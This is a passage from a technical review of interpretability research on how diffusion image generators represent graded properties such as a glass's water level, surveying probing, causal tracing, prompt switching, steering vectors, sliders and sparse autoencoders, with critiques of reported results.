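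They also examined which attributes go together. People's ratings link "is it heavy?" with "is it bigger than a car?", for example, because large things tend to be heavy. Two probes are linked if their weights are more similar, or more opposed, than chance would explain. The table shows how often the links between probes agreed with those in people's ratings.

| Where the probes read | Linked only in people's ratings (%) | Linked only in the probes (%) | Agreement (%) |
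|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 31.5 | 3.7 | 64.8 |
| Denoiser, bottleneck | 19.0 | 10.1 | 70.9 |
| Denoiser, output | 4.0 | 20.2 | 75.8 |

Braunstein and colleagues read this as further evidence for CLIP, because CLIP separates many attributes that people associate, whereas the denoiser's output blends attributes together. But if the aim is to find the most human-like representation, the last column favours the denoiser's output. The number of dimensions may also have affected the result. The CLIP probes had about 120 weights each and the output probes more than 1,500. Random lists of numbers resemble one another less as they get longer, so a similarity of 0.1 would be attributed to chance with 120 weights but count as a link with 1,500.

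### Why "visual decoder" is too strong

The 99.74% figure doesn't show that the probes were accurate. With 200 test nouns, predictions need a correlation of only about 0.12 with the ratings to beat chance at the usual threshold, and a correlation that small explains less than 2% of the variation. The figure also doesn't help to establish whether the property is decided in CLIP or in the denoiser. Even if the denoiser only draws what CLIP specifies, the result is a picture of a bear, and a probe that detects bears can predict that the object is dangerous.

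The lower error at CLIP's last layer is better evidence, but the design favours CLIP. People rated the word "bear" and not the 50 pictures, so all 50 have the same label, and CLIP's vectors for the word are also identical every time. The denoiser's activations change with the seed, which adds noise for a probe that must predict one rating for all 50 pictures. For a linear probe on the output, fur on the left of the grid and fur on the right are also different inputs. The denoiser could contain just as much information about bears in a form that this probe reads less well.

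Because it uses single nouns, this study also compares kinds of object, whereas a graded-prompt test changes the degree of a property in one object. CLIP could have learned from captions that bears are heavy, but that would not help a generator draw the same red ball at 1 kg and at 20 kg. Similarly, "does it contain liquid?" is one of the 229 attributes, and a probe could answer it perfectly for "glass" without any information about how full a particular glass is.

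The text encoder produces the same vectors for every seed, so it can't determine any part of the layout that changes with the noise, such as whether the bear stands on the left or the right. Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg read two such properties, depth and foreground, from the denoiser.

Fullness probably needs both networks. The text vectors might specify "half full", but not the glass's position, height or viewing angle, so the denoiser has to put the water line at the right height for the glass that is taking shape. If it does this correctly for glasses of any shape, it is computing a relation between the level and the container, even if the level came from CLIP. When the prompt is only "a glass of water", the text doesn't specify the level either.

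### Denoisers without a prompt

If the denoiser only decodes text, it should contribute little when there is no text. Linhardt, Morik and colleagues (2024) ran a relevant test in *An Analysis of Human Alignment of Latent Diffusion Models*. They used a dataset of 4.7 million answers from people who looked at three pictures at a time and picked the odd one out. The dataset covers 1,854 pictures, each of a different kind of object.

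The researchers added noise to the same pictures, passed them through Stable Diffusion's denoiser and averaged each layer's activations over the whole picture. They paired the two pictures with the most similar activations and counted the third as the network's odd one out. Guessing would match people's answers 33% of the time, and because people disagree, no method could exceed about 67%. They also repeated the test after fitting a linear transformation that brought the activations closer to people's judgments.

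| Source of the activations | Match with people (%) | After the fitted transformation (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, denoiser without text | 45.3 | 56.3 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, text encoder | 44.3 | not reported |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1, denoiser without text | 43.3 | 54.5 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1, denoiser with the object's name | 44.0 | 57.2 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1, text encoder | 48.5 | 57.4 |

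The text encoder processed only the names of the objects. In version 1.5, which has the same kind of text encoder as the model in Braunstein and colleagues' study, the denoiser did about as well as the text encoder from the picture alone. The denoiser has a slight advantage in this comparison because its score is the best from nine layers and ten noise levels. In version 2.1, the text encoder was clearly ahead before the fitted transformation. After it, the denoiser scored within three points of the text encoder without text and almost matched it with text. None of these scores is high, and Linhardt and colleagues found them comparable to those of networks trained on far fewer images.

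The best match came from the second block after the bottleneck, which Braunstein and colleagues did not probe. The bottleneck scored about five points lower in version 2.1 but only one point lower in version 1.5, so the choice of block matters mainly for version 2.1.

The amount of noise made a large difference. At 90% noise, that block of version 1.5 matched people only 36.7% of the time without text, barely better than guessing, but 44.5% of the time with the prompt "a photo of a" followed by the object's name. Generation starts from pure noise, so in the first steps only the prompt identifies the object. Later, the denoiser can also identify it from the partly formed picture. The text encoder may therefore matter more for an object's properties at the start than towards the end.

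Linhardt and colleagues also predicted 45 dimensions behind people's choices, with labels such as "metal", "shiny" and "liquids". Most were easiest to predict from the same block after the bottleneck, but red, green and yellow were easier to predict from layers nearer the input and output. These dimensions come in degrees, but they describe how strongly a picture is associated with, say, liquids, rather than how much liquid it shows. The dataset has only one picture for each kind of object, so it can't show whether the activations differ between a half-full glass and a full one.

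Stable Diffusion's denoiser also learned from captions during training, so its knowledge of objects could have come from text even when the test prompt was empty. Kadkhodaie, Mallat and Simoncelli (2025) removed this possibility in *Elucidating the representation of images within an unconditional diffusion model denoiser* by training a denoiser on about 1.2 million small images from ImageNet, without captions or labels.

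They then studied its middle block, which has 512 channels (sets of activations that each respond to one kind of pattern anywhere in the image). They averaged each channel over the image to get a list of 512 numbers. Many channels responded to most images, but others were specialised. One responded most to dog faces, another to a bird on a branch, and others to people, left-right symmetry, or cylindrical objects that filled the frame. Each image activated only some of the specialised channels, and its list had an effective size of roughly 100 to 150 numbers.

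To find out what the lists recorded, the researchers generated new images, adjusting them at each step until their lists matched a target image's. The results shared the target's overall layout and many of its details without being copies. When the researchers grouped ImageNet pictures by their lists, the pictures in each group shared what the researchers call the gist of the scene. Dogs fell into groups by pose rather than breed, and cars by the direction they faced rather than make. The groups only partly matched ImageNet's object categories.

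So a denoiser can learn a good deal about images from noise removal alone, and calling it a "visual decoder" understates what it can represent. The result also suggests that a denoiser may learn some properties itself and take others from the caption. Pose, orientation and arrangement help it remove noise and are often missing from captions, while a dog's breed helps less and can be named in the caption. The water level in a glass seems closer to pose and arrangement, because it determines where a large edge lies.

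Kadkhodaie and colleagues didn't test graded properties, and a channel for cylindrical objects might respond equally to empty and full glasses. Their network is also small, with about 13 million weights and no attention layers, so it may work differently from Stable Diffusion's denoiser. A simple next step would be to run photographs of glasses with known water levels through their network. If some combination of the 512 numbers rose steadily with the water level in glasses, jars and bathtubs, the network would have learned a scale of fullness without receiving the word "full".

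### Pictures from halfway through the text encoder

The text encoder is a stack of layers, and a property may take several of them to form. Toker, Orgad and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion Lens*, showed this by generating images from partly processed prompts. They took the vectors from an intermediate layer, applied the encoder's final normalisation step, and gave the result to the denoiser in place of the finished text vectors. They did this for every fourth layer, with four seeds per prompt, in Stable Diffusion 2.1 and in Deep Floyd, whose text encoder is the language model T5. People and the judge model GPT-4V answered about 66,500 questions about the images.

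In Deep Floyd's text encoder, which has about 24 layers, simple prompts produced correct images from earlier layers than complex prompts did. Single objects usually appeared correctly between layers 4 and 16, objects with a colour between 16 and 20, and pairs of coloured objects only between 20 and 24. "A cow" was complete by layer 8, whereas "a yellow dolphin" took until layer 16. The early layers behaved like what the researchers call a "bag of concepts". For "a cake on a cloud", they produced a cake decorated with a cloud, and the cake sat on the cloud only at the last layer.

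When the last layer produced a wrong picture for a prompt with one coloured object or a simple relation, an earlier layer had produced a correct one in about 80% of cases. In those cases, the text encoder had apparently combined the words correctly and then lost the result. The 80% figure may overstate how often this happens, because each failure had about six earlier layers that could succeed by chance. If each earlier layer were right 20% of the time by luck alone, at least one of six would be right 74% of the time.

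Other failures persisted through every layer. For "a black bird and a green bear", the bear was always black. Toker and colleagues suspect that the common phrase "black bear" caused this. The half-full wine glass could be a similar case, since the phrase "wine glass" may be associated with the usual level. Researchers could test this by applying the method to an older generator. If the prompt "a wine glass full to the brim" produced a brimming glass at layer 12 and a half-full one at the last layer, the usual level would be overriding the requested one inside the text encoder. If every layer produced a half-full glass, the cause could be in either network.

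A property missing from the image is weaker evidence than a visible one, because the denoiser was trained on vectors from the last layer, and an earlier layer may hold the property in a form the denoiser can't use. Toker and colleagues' prompts also covered only categories, such as colours, animals and famous people, and not degrees. "Half-full glass" attaches a description to an object, as "yellow dolphin" does, so its representation might also form in the later layers.

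### Restoring one layer at a time

Diffusion Lens shows how far the text encoder has got at each layer. Causal tracing tests which layer's activations are enough to bring a property back after damage to the prompt. Basu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, applied it to Stable Diffusion in three runs:

1. The model draws a normal picture from a prompt such as one for a house in the style of Van Gogh.
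2. The researchers add random noise to the vector for "Van Gogh" before it enters the network, and the style disappears from the picture.
3. They repeat the damaged run but copy the activations of one layer from the normal run. If the style returns, that layer counts as causal.

They used CLIP to score how closely each picture matched the original caption, and tested objects, styles, colours and actions. The only location in the text encoder that restored the picture for all four was the first self-attention layer, at the last word of the phrase that names the object or style. In the denoiser, many layers could restore the picture, and these layers differed between attributes. The first self-attention layer restored style but not objects, colours or actions, and a cross-attention layer in the middle restored only actions.

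An experiment on the network's weights supported the finding about the text encoder. Basu and colleagues recalculated one matrix in the first self-attention layer so that "Van Gogh" produced the same output as a neutral phrase, and the style largely disappeared from the pictures. The same change in any of the other 11 self-attention layers had little effect.

This result need not conflict with Diffusion Lens, in which a prompt took shape gradually over many layers, because the two methods measure different things. The first layer comes immediately after the damage, so repairing it gives every later layer good information. It may be where information about "Van Gogh" enters the computation, with most of the processing still to come. A single successful repair therefore doesn't show that the layer stores everything the encoder has learned about the style.

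The denoiser results need similar care because Basu and colleagues copied activations from a run that was already drawing the right picture. Those activations may have carried the picture itself as well as any information about the style. In a further test, they damaged the vectors for the whole prompt, and copying the activations of some layers still brought back nearly the original picture. The information in those layers is therefore sufficient to produce the property, though the network may have got it from elsewhere.

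Researchers have not yet applied causal tracing to graded properties. Basu and colleagues prepared prompts for object count and viewpoint but concentrated on the other four attributes, because the undamaged model often got these two wrong and the method needs a normal run that succeeds. A researcher could therefore trace fullness in tumblers if the generator draws them correctly, but not in a wine glass that it can't fill. Similarity to a caption would also be a poor score, since a glass that is 60 percent full would probably match "half full" almost as well as one that is 50 percent full.

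### Changing the prompt partway through

A property could become fixed at any point during denoising. *Temporal Concept Dynamics in Diffusion Models via Prompt-Conditioned Interventions* (Sammani, Deligiannis and colleagues, 2025) measures when this happens by changing the prompt during generation. For example, the model might start with "a realistic photo of a person" and switch at a later step to "a realistic photo of an old person". If the finished picture shows an old person, the person's age was not yet fixed when the prompt changed.

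The researchers repeated this with 100 seeds for each switching point. They first discarded seeds that produced the property without being asked, and if too few remained, they also steered the first prompt away from it. A judge model, Qwen-VL-3B, then answered a yes-or-no question about each picture, such as whether the person was old. The success measure, Concept Insertion Success, is the share of pictures that passed:

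$$C(\tau)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}s_i(\tau)$$

where

- $\tau$ is the time of the switch, which runs from 1 (pure noise) down to 0 (finished picture);
- $N$ is the number of seeds;
- $s_i(\tau)$ is 1 if the judge finds the property in picture $i$ after a switch at $\tau$, and 0 if it doesn't.

Success falls as the switch comes later. To summarise the curve, the researchers recorded the latest switch that still reached a given success rate $q$:

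$$\tau_q=\min\{\tau : C(\tau)\ge q\}$$

For example, if $\tau_{50}$ is 0.4, a switch after 60% of the steps still works half the time. A small gap between $\tau_{70}$ and $\tau_{50}$ means the property becomes fixed abruptly.

The tests covered about 800 combinations of property and setting in five models. Style, weather, season, time of day and colour became fixed early and abruptly. Age and gender became fixed around the middle, and accessories such as glasses later still. The early timing for colour fits a finding by Linhardt and colleagues, who could read colours better from the denoiser's innermost layers when the noise was above 50%. It also makes sense that weather and season, which affect the whole picture, become fixed before glasses, which change only a small part of it.

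For accessories, the times differed between models. This table converts them into the share of denoising that was already complete at the switch:

| Model | Latest switch with 50% success | Latest switch with 70% success |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 54% complete | 42% complete |
| SDXL | 59% complete | 47% complete |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 47% complete | 38% complete |

Physical traits became fixed much earlier in Stable Diffusion 3.5, where a switch had to come within the first 31% of the process to work half the time. Sammani and colleagues found that this model and FLUX.1-dev, both trained with flow matching, generally fix properties earlier and more abruptly than Stable Diffusion 2.1, SDXL and PixArt-α. Part of the difference may come from the models' noise schedules, since the amount of noise left at the halfway point may vary between models.

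The setting also affected how late the prompt could be switched. In SDXL, a switch to "baby" worked later at a playground than at a bus stop, while a switch to "teenager" worked later at the bus stop. Medical scrubs could enter the prompt later in a hospital than on a street, and a horse in a living room had to enter earlier than a cat. Unusual combinations generally needed an earlier switch, perhaps because the partly formed picture already contained more of what a usual combination would need. If a generator represented age completely independently of the scene, it probably wouldn't show such differences for babies and teenagers. But the differences don't rule out a shared representation of age, because a baby at a bus stop may also need a pram or an adult, which can't be added late in the process.

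The text encoder alone can't explain these results. After a late switch, the text vectors specify an old person at every remaining step, but the finished picture shows a younger one. The age in the picture therefore depends on the partly formed latent as well as the current text. A denoiser that only decodes text could still behave this way, because it can't easily redraw a face after most of the noise has gone. But the level in the text vectors can differ from that in the picture, and a probe on the text encoder wouldn't detect the difference.

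The network may also represent a property before it becomes fixed. Depth was readable early in Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg's study, and Tinaz and colleagues' work with sparse autoencoders suggests that layout emerges early too. A person's age could likewise be readable well before changing the prompt stops affecting it. Switching the prompt early also changes much more than the one property. In an editing test by Sammani and colleagues, the CLIP similarity between the original and edited pictures was 0.93 for switches with a success rate of 30% and 0.77 for those with a rate of 90%. Some of the successful early switches may have produced a different old person instead of ageing the one already there.

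Switching in the other direction, from "old person" to "person", generally stopped working earlier. One reason may be that "person" doesn't rule out old age, so it doesn't push the picture towards a younger face. A switch from "old person" to "young person" would be a fairer comparison.

Sammani and colleagues tested age as five separate labels, from "baby" to "old", and the judge answered only yes or no. A similar test of fullness could switch the prompt from "25 percent full" to "75 percent full" at different denoising steps and measure the water line in each finished picture. Very early switches should give levels near 75 percent and very late ones levels near 25, provided the generator follows each prompt when it is used alone. Switches in between would be the most informative. If they left individual glasses 40 or 55 percent full, the denoiser would be adjusting the level by degrees,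 whereas if every glass ended up near 25 or 75, the process would look more like a jump between two stored patterns. A jump could also occur because a water line is a sharp edge that is hard to move once formed, so it would help to repeat the test with a property such as rust, which can spread gradually over a surface.

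## Changing the activations to change the property

Switching the prompt partway through denoising, as Sammani and colleagues did, changes everything that the prompt affects. Editing the activations directly allows a narrower change. Suppose a researcher records the activations for many full and many empty glasses, subtracts the empty average from the full average, and adds the difference to the activations while the model draws a new glass. If the water level rises, the difference at least partly controls fullness. If adding twice the difference raises the water further, adding it also makes bathtubs and bookshelves fuller, and the rest of the picture stays the same, then the model has an internal control for fullness that researchers can use.

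The difference is a steering direction. Zeng, Subramani and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation*, write the method as

$$h' = h + \alpha v, \qquad v=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(h_i^{+}-h_i^{-}\right)$$

where $h$ is the list of activations at one layer, $h'$ is the edited list, $v$ is the steering direction, and $\alpha$ sets how much of it to add. A negative $\alpha$ pushes the other way. The pair $h_i^{+}$ and $h_i^{-}$ comes from two inputs that differ only in the attribute, and $N$ is the number of pairs. Zeng and colleagues used 100 pairs per attribute. Their text pairs were sentences like "a person is happy" and "a person is sad". For image pairs, they generated a neutral picture and had an editing model make the person happier in one copy and sadder in another, with the same pose, framing and background.

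Any other consistent difference within the pairs also ends up in $v$. Ekin and Gandelsman (2026), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Text Embedding Interpolation for Continuous Image Steering*, show that when the prompts for age pair a young woman with an old man, the resulting direction also changes gender. For fullness, each pair of prompts should describe the same glass in the same kitchen, once full and once empty.

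To test whether the direction changes the fill level, the researcher plots the measured level against $\alpha$, with a separate line for each object. A second plot shows properties that should stay constant, such as the height of the glass and the camera angle. A random vector of the same length as $v$ serves as a control. The fill-level plot should also show individual seeds, because if ten glasses each jump from empty to full at a different value of $\alpha$, their average level rises gradually even though no glass was ever half full.

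Adding $v$ may push the activations to values that never occur in normal use, so even a perfect plot shows only that the later layers can use $v$, not that they rely on it when someone types "a full glass". The researcher can check this by running that prompt and removing the part of the activations that lies along $v$. If the water level in the image drops, the model was using that direction.

### How far a direction can reach

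Researchers were steering generative adversarial networks (GANs) before diffusion models became common. A GAN's generator turns a list of random numbers, $z$, into a picture in a single pass, and is trained alongside a second network that learns to tell generated pictures from real ones. In *On the "steerability" of generative adversarial networks*, Jahanian, Chai and Isola (2019) looked for directions $w$ such that the picture made from $z+\alpha w$ was a zoomed, shifted or recoloured version of the picture made from $z$. They edited the original picture to make a target, then adjusted $w$ to bring the generator's output as close to the target as possible. In the main experiments, they kept the generator's weights fixed.

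The researchers worked mostly with BigGAN, which generates pictures of 1,000 categories of object. For each type of change, they fitted one direction for all the categories together. They used an object detector to measure the size and position of the object in each picture. Objects in the original pictures were mostly centred, and the shift directions could move the most common position to between 0.3 and 0.7 of the picture's width or height. Larger shifts produced unrealistic pictures. Zooming in enlarged a Persian cat only up to a point, and no setting rotated a pizza.

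The same direction also had different effects on different categories. One colour direction turned red sports cars blue but left fire engines red. Another reddened a jellyfish but not a goldfinch. Jahanian and colleagues attribute this to the training photographs, in which sports cars come in many colours and nearly all fire engines are red. They report that an attribute could be changed further when it varied more in the training data, and that training on shifted or recoloured copies of the photographs extended the range of possible changes.

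The wine glass may be a similar case, so failing to fill one by steering wouldn't rule out a general direction for fullness. Failing to fill tumblers and jars, which people photograph at every level of fullness, would be better evidence against such a direction.

Side effects can also come from the training photographs. *GAN "Steerability" without optimization* (2020) found that walks meant only to zoom in also moved the object's centre. A plot of size against $\alpha$ alone would not have shown this.

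### Sliders for diffusion models

The best-known tool of this kind for diffusion models changes the weights instead of the activations. Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Sliders*, train a small addition to the denoiser for each attribute, called a LoRA (low-rank adaptation):

$$W' = W + \mu BA$$

Here $W$ is one of the denoiser's weight matrices, $B$ and $A$ are two thin matrices that training adjusts, and $\mu$ is the position of the slider. If $W$ is 1,280 by 1,280 and the rank (the width of the thin matrices) is 4, $B$ and $A$ together have 10,240 numbers, compared with about 1.6 million in $W$.

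The training target for a slider defined by text comes from the original model:

$$\epsilon_{\text{slider}}(z_t,c)\approx\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c)+\eta\left[\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c^{+})-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c^{-})\right]$$

where $\epsilon_{\text{slider}}$ is the noise estimate with the LoRA switched on, $\epsilon_\theta$ is the original denoiser's estimate, $c$ is a prompt, $c^{+}$ and $c^{-}$ are prompts for more and less of the attribute, and $\eta$ is a fixed strength. For a fullness slider, the bracket is the difference that "full" rather than "empty" makes to the original model's noise estimate. A program could also compute this sum at every step and train nothing, and *FreeSliders* (2025) presents a training-free version.

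Later papers have rebuilt Concept Sliders in different ways, so results under that name don't all come from the same method. *FreeSliders* puts the LoRA in the attention layers. *CASL* (2026) leaves out the cross-attention layers and switches the slider on only after timestep 500, about halfway through denoising, to avoid changing the rest of the picture. That makes sense for a smile, but a water line may already be in place by then, so a late slider for fullness could have few side effects only because it has little effect at all.

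How much a slider disturbs the picture depends on its strength, and a fair score has to take both into account. In *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language*, Yamamoto, Yoshida and Shimizu (2026) therefore limited the average difference between steered and unsteered pictures, measured with DreamSim, a network trained to match people's judgments of similarity. Across eight attributes, including rain, sepia and pencil sketch, Concept Sliders produced the attribute in 17% of pictures at a limit of 0.3, 57% at 0.4 and 76% at 0.5. Much of the slider's success therefore came with substantial changes to the picture. The 17% figure may be a little low, because the researchers tried only four slider positions and an intermediate one might have met the limit. Their judge model answered yes or no, so the test doesn't measure smoothness.

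Other methods change only the text vectors. Baumann, Krause and colleagues (2024), in *Continuous, Subject-Specific Attribute Control in T2I Models by Identifying Semantic Directions*, add a direction to the CLIP vector of a single word, so a user could age one person in a picture without changing the other. They find the direction either by comparing contrasting prompts, which requires no training, or by optimising it, which they say gives more robust results. Neither approach changes the diffusion model. The method suggests a control for fullness. If a scene contains a glass and a mug, adding a fullness direction to the vector for "glass" should not change the measured level of coffee in the mug.

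Ekin and Gandelsman's method also works on the text vectors and needs no training. A language model writes the contrasting prompts and picks the words to compare, such as "young" and "old" in otherwise identical sentences. The program averages the vectors of those words, takes the difference between the averages, and adds it to the vectors of suitable words in the user's prompt. For example, it changes the vector of "sad" in the prompt "a sad man", or the vector of "man" if the prompt is only "a man".

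The program then searches for a useful range of $\alpha$. It generates pictures at several values and measures how different each picture looks from the next. If the largest difference is too big, it inserts another value between those two pictures. Otherwise, it adjusts the spacing of the values until the differences are about equal. Finally, it discards values whose pictures differ too little or too much from the original. Ekin and Gandelsman measured smoothness by how evenly the attribute changed from one setting to the next. They report that their method beat other training-free methods and was comparable to trained ones.

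This search is useful for someone who wants a slider, but it makes the smoothness of the series less informative about the model. A smile might hardly change between $\alpha=0$ and 5 and then change quickly between 5 and 6. The search would put most of its settings between 5 and 6, so the final series would look even. The series does show that the model can draw the intermediate smiles. To learn how the attribute responds to the vector, a researcher needs to plot it against the original values of $\alpha$.

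### Did the training add the ability?

Training a slider may create a scale of fullness that the original model lacked, so a slider that fills every glass doesn't prove the model had one. The risk depends on what the slider was trained on. A text slider is trained to copy the original model's response to words. If "full" and "empty" made no difference to the model's pictures of wine glasses, the bracketed term in the training target would be close to zero, and the slider would have little to learn from those glasses.

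Gandikota and colleagues also train sliders on pairs of pictures, for changes that are hard to describe in words. The loss is

$$\left\|\epsilon_{\theta_-}(x_t^{A},t)-\epsilon\right\|^2+\left\|\epsilon_{\theta_+}(x_t^{B},t)-\epsilon\right\|^2$$

where $x_t^{A}$ and $x_t^{B}$ are the "before" and "after" pictures with noise $\epsilon$ mixed in, $\theta_-$ is the model with the slider set to negative, and $\theta_+$ is the model with it set to positive. The prompt is empty. These pictures come from outside the model, so a slider trained on photographs of empty and brimming wine glasses could teach it something new.

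The simplest way to check whether training added an ability is to look for it in the original model, using many seeds and wordings. Chen, Chakka and Ghadiyaram's extra training on pictures of empty objects, for example, mostly made an existing ability more reliable. If the original model never draws a wine glass full to the brim in a thousand attempts and the slider produces one every time, the training has probably added something.

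Another check is to train the same slider on a property that the model can't plausibly represent, such as the height of an invented symbol on the side of a glass. If the slider learns this property as quickly as it learned fullness, it has enough capacity to add a property from scratch, so its success with fullness is weak evidence that the original model represents fullness.

The researcher can also train the slider on tumblers alone and test it on bathtubs. The training pictures contain no bathtubs, so if the bathtub fills up, the connection between the two must have come from the original model. Finally, the researcher can check whether the slider shifts activations along the same direction as the words "full" and "empty" did before training. If it does, it is probably using a pattern the original model already had.

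### When the degrees lie on a curve

All these methods assume that the activations for a half-full glass lie on the straight line between those for an empty glass and a full one. Butt, Skierś and colleagues (October 2026) tested that assumption in *Beyond the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, using five ordered prompts for each attribute. For hair, the levels were straight, slightly wavy, wavy, curly and coily, and for age they ran from preteen to elderly. They generated all five images from the same noise and recorded what block 18 of FLUX.1 added to the activations.

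The three middle levels were well off the line between the two ends. To measure this, the researchers took the change in activations from the first level to each later level and calculated how much of it pointed away from the line. A score of 0 means the level is exactly on the line, and 1 means the change is at right angles to it. The middle levels always scored above 0.4 and typically above 0.7.

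Butt and colleagues conclude that at most 30% of the change lies along the line, but this seems mistaken. If the score is a ratio of lengths, as its name ("residual norm") suggests, then by Pythagoras a score of 0.7 leaves $\sqrt{1-0.7^2}\approx 0.71$ of the length along the line. The middle levels are still far from the line, but much of the change lies along it.

They then replaced the line with a curve. Their method, KANSteer, trains one function, $e$, to estimate where an activation $x$ sits on the scale, and another, $\gamma$, to give the point on the curve at any position. The original generator stays fixed. The steering step is

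$$x' = x+\gamma\big(e(x)+\alpha\big)-\gamma\big(e(x)\big)$$

so the direction depends on how curly the hair already is. If $\gamma$ is a straight line, this becomes ordinary steering.

The researchers fitted the curve on 800 seeds and tested it on 600 others per level. Directional CLIP measures whether the picture changed in the way the prompt describes. FID measures how far a set of pictures is from those the model draws when prompted for each level directly. Each cell gives the result for the line, then for the curve:

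| Test | Directional CLIP (higher is better) | FID (lower is better) | Share of activation change unexplained (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-schnell, 1 step | 0.108, 0.170 | 47.9, 28.6 | 0.62, 0.47 |
| FLUX.1-schnell, 4 steps | 0.086, 0.149 | 38.2, 28.3 | 0.49, 0.45 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 0.053, 0.110 | 46.7, 33.8 | 0.54, 0.48 |
| FLUX.1-schnell, fitted on first three levels only | 0.050, 0.110 | 89.1, 61.7 | 0.69, 0.55 |

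The curve did better throughout. With steering along a straight line, hair tended to stay straight as $\alpha$ rose and then suddenly turn curly, whereas steering along the curve produced wavy hair in between. The curve still left about half of the change in activations unexplained. It was also not very curved, since a straight line accounted for 75% of its variation for hair and 86% for facial expression. Some of the curve's advantage may therefore come from a better choice of direction, or from taking each picture's starting point into account.

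A curve through five levels also doesn't show that the model has a continuous, curved scale. The model could instead have five separate patterns, for "straight", "slightly wavy", "wavy", "curly" and "coily", that the researchers have connected with a curve. The last row of the table is slight evidence for a continuous scale, because a curve fitted only on straight to wavy hair also produced curly and coily hair. But its scores average over all five levels, including the three used for fitting. Fitting the curve without a middle level, such as "wavy", would be a useful further test, especially if the curve could also produce degrees of waviness that have no name.

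Fullness could lie on a curve even if a model represented it perfectly. For example, a model could divide a glass into four horizontal bands, with one activation for each that is 1 if the band contains water and 0 if it doesn't. An empty glass is then (0, 0, 0, 0), a half-full one is (1, 1, 0, 0), and a full one is (1, 1, 1, 1). The midpoint of the straight line from empty to full is (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), which would be something like faint water all the way up. On the measure that Butt and colleagues used, the half-full glass would score 0.71, as far from the line as their typical middle levels. But the average of the four activations rises in equal steps with the water, so a linear probe could read the water level without error even if linear steering failed to produce the levels in between.

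A jump from empty to full under linear steering is weak evidence against a representation of fullness. The researcher should also try steering between neighbouring levels, such as from 40 to 50 percent, and check whether the steering directions change gradually along the scale or are unrelated.

### One direction for words and pictures

Zeng and colleagues asked whether a direction found in text can also change pictures. They studied three autoregressive models, UniAR, Emu3.5 and Liquid, each of which uses the same weights to produce words and images. If a direction taken only from sentences about happy and sad people makes a generated picture happier, that direction can't be a pattern of pixels picked up from example pictures.

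They tested eight attributes with 20 neutral prompts each, such as a wooden chair in a large empty room, and added the directions to a range of neighbouring layers. A judge model compared the steered output with the unsteered one and said which showed more of the attribute. The researchers calculated how often it was right across all steering strengths, then divided the score of the borrowed direction by that of a direction found in the same medium. A result of 1 means that the borrowed direction worked equally well. These are averages over the three models:

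| Attribute | Text direction used on images | Image direction used on text |
|---|---|---|
| Emotion | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Age | 1.45 | 0.60 |
| Cleanness | 0.97 | 0.69 |
| Size | 1.12 | 0.32 |
| Distance | 0.93 | 0.82 |
| Colour | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| Left or right | 0.08 | 0.01 |

The scores above 1 are less impressive than they look because they compare text directions with directions found in images, which steered images rather badly in Emu3.5 and Liquid. UniAR gives a cleaner result because its image directions worked well. Its text directions recovered 84% of the effect on images when the researchers added them to the middle layers, and its image directions recovered 74% of the effect on text.

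Adding the text direction for "happy" may just be another way of putting the word "happy" in the prompt. This is hard to rule out for most of the attributes, since the models learned from captioned pictures. It explains less well the effect of a direction that Zeng and colleagues took from formal and colloquial versions of the same sentence, such as "I need to go" and "I gotta go". The direction made the people in UniAR's pictures dress more formally, though neither version mentions clothes. This was a qualitative example, without a score.

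In UniAR's middle layers, the direction from sad to happy was similar for pictures and sentences, with a cosine similarity of 0.47, where random directions would give about 0. The activations themselves were far apart, and the average happy picture was more than ten times closer to the average sad picture than to the average happy sentence. A probe for a single "happy" region shared by pictures and sentences would have missed this similarity.

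The test did not measure how much an attribute changed, because the judge only chose which of two outputs had more of it. The judge's choices agreed moderately well with people's (Cohen's kappa of 0.62, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Diffusion models with a separate text encoder may also behave differently. The eight attributes did not include fullness, but it would be easy to test a direction built from "the glass is empty" and "the glass is full" in the same way.

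### Sparse autoencoders

Steering directions from contrasting pairs have a built-in bias: the researcher finds only what the pairs were designed to show. A sparse autoencoder instead looks for recurring patterns without a list of attributes. In one common version,

$$f=\mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(h-b)\big),\qquad \hat{h}=W_{\text{dec}}f+b$$

where $h$ is a list of activations, $f$ is a much longer list of feature strengths, and $\hat{h}$ is an attempt to rebuild $h$ from them. TopK keeps the $k$ largest strengths and sets the rest to zero. Training adjusts the matrices $W_{\text{enc}}$ and $W_{\text{dec}}$ and the constant $b$ to make $\hat{h}$ as close to $h$ as possible. Because only a few features can be active at once, each tends to stand for something that occurs repeatedly. A researcher looks at the pictures that activate a feature most strongly and gives it a name. Each column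 of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is also a steering direction for its feature.

Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi used this method in *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models* (2025). Before the first denoising step was complete, they could predict the rough composition of the final picture from the positions of the active features. Changing features early in denoising altered the composition. Changing them in the middle altered the style but not the composition, and changing them near the end affected only fine texture.

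In *Revelio* (2025), Kim, Thomas and Ghadiyaram used sparse autoencoders to compare the visual information in different layers and at different denoising steps. They found features with recognisable meanings and used probes to check what the activations contained.

A feature that represents water level should get stronger as the level rises, as the feature in *DifFRACT* did with the number of red apples. Fitting a label such as "full glass" isn't enough. A sparse autoencoder might also divide a single scale into separate features for "nearly empty", "half full" and "brimming", particularly if the scale is curved. Someone looking at these features one by one could mistake a continuous scale for a set of stored patterns. Plotting them all against the water level would help, because neighbouring features on a continuous scale should overlap, with one gradually weakening as the next strengthens.

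### Finding the components behind wetness and door colour

In work from November 2026, Yamamoto and colleagues trained a language model to use the activations of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium to answer questions about a picture. A small network compresses the activations and passes them to the language model along with a question such as "Is the main subject wet or dry?". Training used about 2.5 million questions and answers from 500,000 generated pictures.

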